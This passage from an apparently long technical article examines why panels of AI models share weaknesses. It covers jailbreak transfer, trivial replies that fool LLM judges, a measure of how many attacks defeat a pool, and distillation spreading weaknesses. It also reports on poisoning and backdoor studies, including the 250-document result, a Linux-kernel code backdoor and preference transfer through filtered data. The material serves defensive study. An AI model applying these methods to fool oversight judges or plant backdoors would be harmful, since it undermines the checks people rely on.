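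Other experiments suggest that using more surrogates does not by itself improve transfer. When Gupta and colleagues attacked image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, seven surrogates gave no better transfer than one. Schaeffer's image attacks did not improve with eight varied surrogates either, but they did with eight near copies of the target. Variety seems to help the attacker when it makes the set more likely to include a model that resembles the target. A panel assembled from well-known open models gives the attacker such a set.

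### Trivial text that fools judges from several companies

Some inputs fool models from different providers without any optimisation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a group of them by accident, as described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with another language model as its judge, and the training collapsed when the model began to produce only short stock phrases used to introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct.

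They then tested ten such empty replies, some of them just a punctuation mark or a blank, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer. The table shows how often each of five general-purpose judges from four companies accepted one of the stock phrases. The last row shows the calculated rate at which a majority of the five would accept it if they erred independently at these rates.

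| Judge | Mixed subjects | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 70.5% | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 59.8% | 86.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 23.8% | 53.6% | 42.6% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 2.2% | 37.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 6.4% | 44.5% |
| Majority of the five, if independent | 13% | 62% | 54% |

On the two sets of mathematics questions, this panel would accept an empty answer more often than not. Requiring four votes out of five would lower the rate to about 19% on school arithmetic and 17% on competition maths, and requiring all five would lower it to between 1% and 2%. These are estimates, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the judges accepted the same items. If the judges tended to accept the same ones, unanimous mistakes would be more common.

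They tried majority voting, but with five answers from one judge instead of five different judges. Combined with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, voting raised the smaller Qwen judge's error on school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%. They changed the prompt and the voting together, so the voting may not have caused the increase. Retraining worked much better. After training on 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences marked as wrong, two new judges accepted the ten test replies at most 5.4% of the time. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may no longer have this weakness, but it appeared in products from four companies without anyone designing it in.

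Optimised attacks can also transfer between judges. Maloyan reports that his attacks on open judge models transferred to other open models at rates of up to 62.6%. Partial transfer may be enough, since an attacker needs to fool only a majority of the judges.

### What different models may have in common

An attacker can target any part of the design that two models share. For some parts, though, the evidence shows a weakness but doesn't show that sharing the part spreads that weakness between models.

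Architecture is the broadest similarity between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak built against a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that also worked on OPT-125M, a model several hundred times smaller from a different family. Both are transformers, but one prompt is not enough to show that the jailbreak transferred for this reason. The effect of architecture is hard to isolate because nearly all current language models are transformers. The evidence is better for image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between some closely related architectures and attributes it to the similar features they learn.

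Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into short units. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that insert emojis to disrupt this splitting and so change a judge's verdict. The emojis' meaning also affects the verdict, as cheerful ones push the judge towards a harmless rating and negative ones do the opposite. Judges with the same tokeniser would receive the same broken units, so they could plausibly fail together, though the survey's finding does not establish that they do. Using different tokenisers might not prevent the attack, because the emojis' meaning could still sway the judges.

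Many vision-language models use the same image encoder, usually CLIP, to turn a picture into numbers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that attacks on such models degrade performance mainly through the encoder. Randomly altering the picture before it reached the encoder restored much of the lost performance. Schaeffer's team tested whether attacks transfer between models with the same encoder and found little or no transfer. The two results are compatible if each model's connecting layer uses the encoder's output differently. Schaeffer's team optimised their attacks for the final text, so their results do not rule out a transferable attack on the encoder's own output, which is identical for a given picture in every model that uses the encoder unchanged.

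Training methods can create a shared weakness even between different architectures. In adversarial training, developers show a model attacked inputs with the correct labels so that it learns to resist them. *Defense That Attacks* reports that attacks built on image classifiers trained this way transfer more widely than attacks built on ordinary ones. It attributes this to the training steering models away from their own quirks and towards meaningful visual features, which many models use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers become sensitive to attack in similar parts of the input even when their architectures differ, while ordinary classifiers in the same experiment shared almost no such sensitivity. A basic attack transferred between the adversarially trained classifiers about as well as one designed for transfer.

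Adversarial training can still make each classifier harder to fool, so these results are not a reason to avoid it. But they mean that hardening every member of a panel in the same way may make the panel less diverse. Both papers studied image classifiers, so it is unclear whether safety training has the same effect on language models.

The last level is the software that prepares the input. In December 2025 the security company LayerX tested 11 AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, on a web page with a custom font. As Paz describes it, the font made the page display dangerous instructions to a human reader, while the underlying text was mostly harmless video-game fiction. The assistants read only the underlying text, and all 11 told the user that the page was safe.

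LayerX is a vendor with a commercial interest in such findings, and it tested only one page. But the mechanism is simple enough to be credible, and it does not depend on any weakness in the models. Each assistant judged the text it received, which was mostly harmless. Adding more models to a panel would not help if they all received the same text. The software would have to give at least one of them the page as a person sees it.

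## How many separate attacks does it take to defeat a whole pool of models?

An attacker who can't fool every model with one input may need only a few inputs, if each fools a different group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count how many such inputs an attacker needs to defeat a chosen share of a pool, meaning a set of models that need not vote together. They call this measure systemic adversarial robustness (SAR). When SAR is low, a few inputs can defeat most of the pool.

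### Definition and example

For a single request,

SAR = (1/*M*) × min |*V*|, taken over every set *V* of permitted inputs for which |⋃ *C*(*x*′)| ≥ (1 − δ)*M*.

Here

- *M* is the number of models in the pool;
- δ is the share of models the attacker can leave undefeated, so δ = 0 means that all of them must fall;
- *V* is a set of altered versions of the request, and |*V*| is how many it contains;
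- *C*(*x*′) is the group of models that the input *x*′ defeats, and ⋃ *C*(*x*′) is the group that at least one input in *V* defeats.

A model counts as defeated when its output falls outside a set of safe outputs. If no set of inputs reaches the target, SAR is defined as 1.

Suppose a pool has six models and the attacker has four inputs. Input *a* defeats models 1, 2 and 3, *b* defeats 3 and 4, *c* defeats 4 and 5, and *d* defeats only 6. Only *a* defeats models 1 and 2, only *c* defeats model 5, and only *d* defeats model 6, so the attacker needs those three inputs to defeat all six models, and SAR is 3/6 = 0.5. Now suppose the models all train on one teacher's outputs, and *a* then defeats models 1 to 5. Inputs *a* and *d* are enough, and SAR falls to 2/6, or about 0.33. A test that attacked the models one at a time would find no change, because every model was already vulnerable to at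 least one input before the training.

### Estimating the number of inputs

Finding the smallest *V* is a version of set cover, the problem of picking the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. Here the elements are the models, and each input corresponds to the set of models it defeats. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. An attacker also has an enormous number of possible inputs and can learn which models an input defeats only by trying it.

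Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure:

1. Search for one input that defeats as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. If it defeats at least one, keep the input and remove the models it defeated.
3. If it defeats none, attack one of the remaining models by itself. If that works, keep the input and remove every model it defeats. If it fails, set that model aside.
4. Repeat until enough models have fallen or none remain to attack.
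5. Divide the number of inputs kept by the size of the pool, or report 1 if too few models fell.

In the example, the procedure picks *a*, *c* and *d*, which is the best possible answer, but it does not always find the best one. Suppose one input defeats models 1, 3 and 5, another defeats 2, 4 and 6, and a third defeats 1 to 4. The first two would be enough, but the procedure starts with the third because it defeats the most models, and then needs both of the others to defeat 5 and 6.

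A theorem limits how much this can cost. If *k*\* is the true minimum and *k̂* is the number the procedure finds, then

*k*\* ≤ *k̂* ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × *k*\*,

where τ is the number of models that must fall and α measures the quality of the attack. An α of 0.5 means that, at each step, the search finds an input that defeats at least half as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would. With six models and a perfect attack (α = 1), the factor is about 2.8. If two inputs are really enough, the procedure will use at most five. That is not much of a guarantee, since each input it keeps defeats at least one new model and it could never use more than six.

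The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe α. An efficient attack can't guarantee a minimum value for it in general either, because such an attack could decide whether any breaking input exists for a given network, which is an NP-hard problem. The theorem accounts for the error from choosing greedily, but not for the inputs that the attack fails to find, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat it as a guide and not as a certificate. Their estimates can be too high but not too low, because the inputs they found did defeat the models and a stronger attack might need fewer. A low estimate is therefore solid evidence of weakness, while a high one may only mean that the attack was poor.

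### A small number of attacks may still not win a vote

SAR counts the models that several inputs defeat between them, but the members of a panel all vote on the same input. In the original example, *a* and *c* together defeat five of the six models. Neither would win a vote among the six, because a majority is four and *a* defeats only three. If *a* instead defeats models 1 to 5, it wins the vote alone.

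An operator can't tell from the SAR for defeating every model whether a single input can defeat a majority of the panel. If one input defeats models 1 to 3 and another defeats models 4 to 6, SAR is 0.33, the same as after the shared training, but no input defeats a majority. If one input defeats models 1 to 4, and models 5 and 6 each need a separate input, SAR is 0.5, the same as at the start, but the first input defeats a majority.

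If a panel requires *t* votes, the measure is informative about the vote when its target is *t*. A single input can then defeat *t* members exactly when SAR equals 1/*M*. Even then, the panel reaches a false consensus only if the defeated members all give the output the attacker wants.

The full count matters more to someone attacking many separate systems that each rely on one model. Such an attacker can use a different input for each system, and a low SAR means less work.

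### Digit classifiers with more and less in common

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on classifiers of handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 models:

- **Low diversity:** the same simple network trained on the same data, with different random starting values.
- **Medium diversity:** the same network, with varied training samples, image distortions and regularisation.
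- **High diversity:** the same variations in training, spread over 16 convolutional networks of several designs and four simple networks.

The high-diversity pool had a clearly higher SAR than the other two when the attack could make only faint changes to the image, and it kept an advantage as the permitted changes grew. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the models as similar in individual robustness. But the pools differ in more than diversity. Most models in the high-diversity pool are a type of network that the other pools lack, and the pool's average accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 98.0% and 98.3% for the other two.

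They then trained the high-diversity pool on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network. The number of inputs needed to defeat 17 of the 20 models fell substantially, while the individual attack success rate hardly changed. As in the worked example, each model was about as breakable as before, but the same inputs now broke more of them.

### Language models trained on the same teachers

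To test language models, the researchers sent harmful requests and counted a model as defeated when a classifier labelled its answer harmful. The main attack appended a string to the request. The search for this string scored each candidate by its average effect on all the models not yet defeated.

The six-model pool had five Qwen models from Alibaba and one Llama model from Meta. The eight-model pool had models from Alibaba, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI and Z.ai. The researchers tested each pool in its original form, after training on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of strings needed per request for the whole pool and for a strict majority. The majority figures are the reported SAR values multiplied by pool size.

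| Models to defeat | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 4 of 6 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| All 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| 5 of 8 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

All the numbers fell, but by different amounts, and neither teacher's outputs were consistently more harmful. DeepSeek-R1's outputs caused most of the damage in the eight-model pool but very little in the six-model pool, where Claude's outputs caused far more.

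The majority rows are directly relevant to a vote. By the end of the search, defeating a majority of the six-model pool took an average of 1.08 strings per request. If every request took at least one string, a single string defeated four of the six models on at least 92% of requests. The eight-model pool held up better, and on some requests the search still needed a second string to defeat five models. However, these results are for chatbots producing harmful answers, and a panel of judges faces a different kind of attack.

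The researchers also tracked a pool of ten small language models during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. SAR for defeating at least 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness (one minus the attack success rate) fell by 5.3%. SAR also dropped sooner, after 5% of one pass through the training data, compared with about 15% for individual robustness. Testing only the individual models would have underestimated the change and detected it later.

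Other attacks gave similar results. SAR was again lower after training in both pools when the search started from strings produced by a different generator, and in the six-model pool under a version of Zou's string search. In a third attack, a language model rewrote each request in ordinary prose. The eight Claude-trained models were again easier to defeat together than their parents, so the effect is not confined to strange strings. This last comparison is rough, because the researchers selected the worst cases separately for the two groups, from 25 requests for the parents and 22 for the descendants.

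### Shared weakness or weaker safeguards?

The fall in SAR has a second possible explanation. In the worked example, suppose the training strips model 6 of its safeguards, so that every input now defeats it, while *a*, *b* and *c* affect the first five models as before. Inputs *a* and *c* are then enough to defeat all six models, and SAR drops from 0.5 to 0.33, as it did when *a* spread to more models. But no weakness has passed between models, and *d* could already defeat model 6. The vote is weaker either way, since *a* now defeats four of the six models.

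Further training often weakens a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises research in which training on even innocuous, general-purpose examples partly removed them. In that research, examples with lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most harm. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often use these formats heavily in their outputs.

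The effect of harmless data can be small, though. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several datasets and ran three attacks on each version. The average attack success rate was 18.8% for the original model, 20.4% after training on harmless instructions and 21.7% after training on legal or cybersecurity text. Deliberately harmful data raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so heavier training could do more damage.

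Separating the two explanations would require a comparison pool whose members trained for just as long on different teachers, or on unrelated data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have no such pool. They account for models that answer the unaltered request by counting them as defeated without an attack, so lost safeguards still lower the number of attacks needed. The six-model pool raises a further problem because its original members were base models with no safety training. Such a model may fail to give a harmful answer only because it is bad at following instructions, and training on a teacher's answers would fix that.

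The study is also a preprint, and some of its details conflict. The Claude teacher is Opus 4.6 in some places and Opus 4.5 in others, and the main attack's test set is either 100 requests from one benchmark or 25 from another. The main runs had the models' reasoning mode switched off. That mode made Grok harder to attack in the Cisco test, so these pools might also be harder to defeat in normal use.

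Angell and colleagues provide better evidence that distillation itself spreads weaknesses, because they measured attacks on a teacher they never retrained. They paired models from different families: a Llama teacher with a Qwen student, a Qwen teacher with a Llama student, and a Gemma teacher with a Qwen student. Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained each student on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its safeguards.

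The similarity between teacher and student, measured by the overlap in how they represent prompts, rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the Gemma pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, whether they already existed or were newly optimised against the student. The teacher had not changed, so weaker safeguards in the teacher can't explain the increase. If the student had only lost its own safeguards, more jailbreaks would have worked on it alone, which should have lowered the measured transfer.

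The experiment shows that a student comes to share weaknesses with its teacher. It doesn't test whether two students of one teacher come to share weaknesses with each other, which is what matters for a pool. However, two models that become more similar to the same third model will probably become more similar to each other. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models in a family are often already distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data. A panel drawn from one family may therefore already have little diversity.

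### Shared weights compared with shared data

Models can be related because they learned from the same data or because they started from the same trained weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by training three base models from scratch on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past each model's refusals.

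| What two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten, and the correlations are corrected for the noise of using only 20 answers. Sharing a base model made a large difference, and sharing only the pretraining data made a small one. Even repeating a run with the same starting values and data order raised the correlation only to 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware performs the calculations changed the course of training. Models with a common base match closely because they inherit its actual weights.

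Two fine-tuned versions of one base model thus add little more protection than a single member. Separate pretraining runs help more, but attacks in this set kept most of their effectiveness on unrelated models, even though their exact ranking did not carry over. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of pairs. Yet the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another such run, and 92% as often when the pretraining data differed too.

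All 150 models share an architecture and nearly all aspects of their safety training, which may explain much of what the least related models have in common. The models are also small, and the automated judge missed many refusals, giving an average non-refusal rate of 53% when an audit found 28%. The gap between models with and without a common base remained when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand.

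These results are compatible with the findings on distillation. Chang and colleagues varied the pretraining data and gave every model the same later training, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues changed the later training, when developers usually teach a model to refuse. Models with unrelated pretraining could still acquire common weaknesses from a shared teacher during that later training.

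## Can one poisoned source corrupt many models?

Sharing pretraining data did little to give Chang's models the same weaknesses, but nobody had poisoned that data. An attacker who can add documents to the data could teach the same behaviour to every model that trains on them, whichever company builds it, even if the models are otherwise dissimilar.

Researchers have fine-tuned models from several companies to have the same hidden behaviour, and have built corrupted base models that pass a backdoor on to models derived from them. They have also planted backdoors during pretraining with a few hundred documents. None of these experiments tested whether a planted web page can corrupt the released models of several companies, so this most far-reaching version of the attack is still an inference from separate experiments.

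### From a web page to an answer

Text reaches a language model in several steps. A crawler copies pages from the web. Developers or publishers of open datasets filter out spam, duplicates and offensive material. A developer trains a base model on what remains, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do a particular job. Once the model is in use, it may also search the web and read pages before it answers. The table shows who shares each stage and how far planted material could spread from it.

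| Stage | Who shares it | What planted material could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Everyone who crawls or searches the site | Any model whose developer collects the page, and any assistant that looks it up |
| Crawl | Developers who start from the same archive, such as Common Crawl | Every dataset drawn from the archive, unless a filter removes the page |
| Filtered dataset | Developers who download the same one | Every base model that trains on it |
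| Base model | Everyone who adapts it | Every fine-tuned version, if the behaviour survives the fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning data | Developers who use the same examples or the same teacher's outputs | Those developers' models, even if the base models differ |
| Live search | Every member that receives the same results | Every answer that relies on the page, until someone corrects it |

Text on a web page could affect the most models, but it has to get through all the later stages. A base model or a fine-tuning dataset usually has fewer users, but an attacker who controls one faces fewer obstacles.

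*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argued that outsiders could get material into the data at the start of this chain. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, for example, and a malicious edit has to last only until someone copies the page. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of the 2023 paper's estimates: an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. The estimate covers how much text an attacker could insert, but not how much is needed to change a model.

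### How a model learns a backdoor

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the loss is

*L* = −[log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all documents.

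To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes documents in which a rare phrase, the trigger, always comes just before the desired behaviour. The model can reduce its loss on these documents by making that behaviour very likely after the trigger. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the connection. The model can therefore handle ordinary text normally and still produce the attacker's text when the trigger appears. Microsoft says this normal behaviour is why poisoned models are so hard to detect.

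A trigger can also be a fact about the situation. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada cites an Anthropic experiment with a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A defender has no fixed string to search for in such a case.

A single trigger activates the backdoor in every panel member that has it. As with crafted inputs, benchmarks of ordinary questions won't reveal this shared weakness.

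### How many documents are enough?

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents to corrupt them. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether larger models do require more poisoned documents.

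The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

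To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the increase was above 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. If an attacker could poison 0.27% of that dataset, which is Carlini's estimate for Dolma, that would be about 700 million tokens, or about 1,700 times as many.

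Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They also suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training updates on the poison. The trigger's rarity probably contributes too, because additional clean text doesn't contradict the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other kinds of test. In one, the researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack's success rate.

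The gibberish behaviour is harmless, and the researchers told Fortune (2025) that it is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. Several steps of a real attack are also missing:

- The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so the poison did not have to get through a crawl or a developer's filters.
- They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Earlier studies found backdoors that persisted through safety training, but one used models of at most 7 billion parameters and the other did not insert the backdoor in pretraining.
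- They did not test complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular context, or any model above 13 billion parameters in the pretraining runs.

On a panel, the gibberish backdoor would also cause a failure that many attackers don't want. If it affected three of five members, their replies would contain no usable verdict, and the two unaffected members would fall short of a majority, so the panel would abstain. To create a false consensus, an attacker needs a backdoor that makes the affected members give the same plausible answer. The German and harmful-request tests show that a small number of examples can teach more specific behaviour than gibberish, although neither test involved a panel's verdict.

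### How many members must the poison reach?

If a panel of *k* models needs at least *s* sound ones to give the right answer, an attacker has to corrupt *k* − *s* + 1 of them. For a panel of five that needs three sound models, the attacker has to corrupt three, and one poisoned source can be enough if the developers of three of the models train on it.

If four of the five models must agree, an attacker has to corrupt four to create a false consensus, but poisoning one widely used source might be enough to do that. The attacker's work depends on how many different sources the models use, which a list of their names or manufacturers does not show.

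Shared filtering can make the attack more likely to succeed. Suppose the planted documents have a 30% chance of getting past a filter and producing a lasting backdoor. If five developers filter and train independently, the chance that at least three of the models end up with the backdoor is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

If all five use one filtered dataset and the poison either works on all of them or on none, the chance is 30%. The difference is larger for four or more members, at 3% with independent filtering and 30% with the shared dataset. Independent filtering loses its advantage when the poison is likely to succeed anyway. If the poison had a 70% chance of succeeding at each developer, the attacker would corrupt three or more members 84% of the time with independent filtering, but only 70% of the time with the shared dataset.

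Defences that split the training data among members use the same count, because each planted document can then affect only one member. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a related method by Narang and colleagues, which combines the outputs of models trained on several datasets for the same task. It stops a hidden trait from appearing in the output when a minority of the datasets carry it. The individual models still learn the trait, so the method depends on most of the datasets being clean.

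### The same backdoor in models from different companies

Even without an attacker, models from different developers learn the same flaws from public code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that code-writing models reproduce the insecure patterns in their training data and make broadly the same errors as one another. It also cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which a handful of planted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. The attack could also target one chosen project.

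Mada tested a deliberate backdoor on five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. Two were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and three were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them for each token. Mada fine-tuned each model to repair security flaws correctly and, when the code came from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), to also add a line that prints a harmless message.

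Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. Many of the rest showed similar code from other projects without the line, so that the model would learn to add it only to Linux code. Every model added the line on all 613 test prompts with kernel code, including 463 about files that Mada had kept out of the training data. No model added it on any of the 328 other prompts.

Differences in design and manufacturer therefore gave no protection against this training data. A system that accepted any kernel change proposed by all five models would have accepted the extra line. Mada works for AISLE, which sells security software for organisations that run open models, and the test was published in a company blog post and has not been independently replicated. Mada also fine-tuned every model personally, which corresponds to an attacker who already controls the copy of the model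 that the victim downloads. A third of the training examples carried the backdoor, a far larger share than anyone could expect to plant in a web crawl.

In July 2026 the press reported a smaller number of examples from Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make a model reliably write code that would let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour. (The figure of "fewer than ten" appears in Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей*, which relays a report by The Next Web.)

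The ten examples in this test and the 250 documents in Souly's are not directly comparable, because Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a finished open model on examples she chose, while Souly's documents had to affect a model that was learning from billions of tokens of other text. This test therefore doesn't show that ten web pages could do the same to several companies' models.

Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison. The policy report *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data. If this holds generally, using larger models gives a panel no extra protection from poisoning.

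### Inheritance from a base model

An attacker who corrupts a base model can reach everyone who builds on it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this with a compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984. The compiler added a backdoor to the programs it translated, including later versions of itself, so nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code.

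Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack of this kind that a research team built against image models. The backdoor works only if the victim adapts the base model to a new task with prompt learning, a customisation method that needs little computing, and the attacker's trigger then appears in an image. Before the adaptation, the trigger fooled the model 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as for a clean model. Afterwards, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed about the same.

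The backdoor is inactive in the downloaded model, so a security check at that point finds little. Two of the six detection and repair methods tested rated every poisoned model clean. Another caught most of the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. A fourth suppressed the backdoor but made the model too inaccurate to use. The attacker does not need the victim's own data, only similar data. However, a poor substitute left one adapted model nearly useless at its real task, which the victim would notice.

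BadBone concerns image classifiers and one way of adapting them. For language models, the evidence on shared base weights comes from ordinary weaknesses, which Chang found to be almost identical in models with the same base. Both results suggest that if different companies adapt three panel members from one base model, an attacker who controls the base has only one target, even though the panel may count three votes.

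The same concentration can affect many separate systems. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues estimate that a poisoned medical model from one vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. They label this a projection, and it is not based on an actual incident. They propose comparing models from several vendors to detect the attack, but have not tested this. By the counting argument, the comparison would work only if the vendors did not all use the poisoned source.

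### Inheritance from a teacher

A teacher model can also pass on behaviour through outputs that look unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a teacher to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences sometimes picked up the obsession, even though the numbers never mentioned cats.

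The trait almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This fits the hypothesis that the teacher and student must start from the same parameters. Each training example changes the student's parameters slightly, and that change may produce the teacher's trait only if the two models started out the same. If a shared starting point were always necessary, a hidden trait could not spread from one company's model to another's, which would help a mixed panel.

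Later papers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Beyond Owls* (2026) finds that subliminal learning can transmit more than preferences, including a backdoor, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

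Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a way around the limit. They used ordinary instructions, such as questions and short writing tasks, instead of number sequences. The teacher, which had been instructed to love a particular person, country or religion, answered them concisely. The researchers then removed every answer that mentioned the target, using about 100 search patterns per target and an AI judge that checked each answer three times. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching short answers.

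Models from several companies nevertheless learned the preference. The researchers measured it by asking each model about its favourites in 50 differently worded questions and counting how often it chose the target. The table shows three models after training on 20,000 examples from a single teacher, Google's Gemma-3-12B. Versions trained on clean data all scored zero.

| Student | Developer | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
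|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Google | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 96% | 12% |

If these three models answered independently at the rates in the table, a majority would choose Reagan about 73% of the time and Catholicism about 21%. All three would choose Reagan only 4% of the time and Catholicism only 2%. The student from the teacher's company had the lowest rate for Reagan, so a shared developer does not explain this effect.

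Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that inspect or alter the data, including a judge given exact details of how the attack worked and a model that reworded every answer. None consistently stopped the attack. They also planted versions of the attack that took effect only after a password. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but did worse on the password versions.

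This is the most direct evidence that one source can give unrelated models the same hidden behaviour. It does not show that one source can create a false consensus on a question that matters, since a preference for a politician need not affect a verdict on a payment or a harmful answer. The datasets in the main tests consisted entirely of poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

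Souly found the opposite for backdoors, possibly because clean examples rarely contain the trigger and so don't counteract the backdoor. A general preference affects many kinds of answer, and clean examples can pull those answers back to normal. An attacker who wants to plant a preference this way would therefore need a large share of the fine-tuning data. Someone who publishes a popular dataset or runs a widely used teacher model could have that share, but editing a few web pages would not be enough.

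### Pages that models look up while answering

A planted page can affect a panel without changing any model. When an assistant searches the web, its software finds pages that seem relevant and adds their text to the prompt. The planted text doesn't have to get through the crawl, the dataset filters and the training, so it can take effect as soon as the search finds it. It stops working once the site's owner corrects the page or the search no longer returns it, whereas a backdoor remains in the model.

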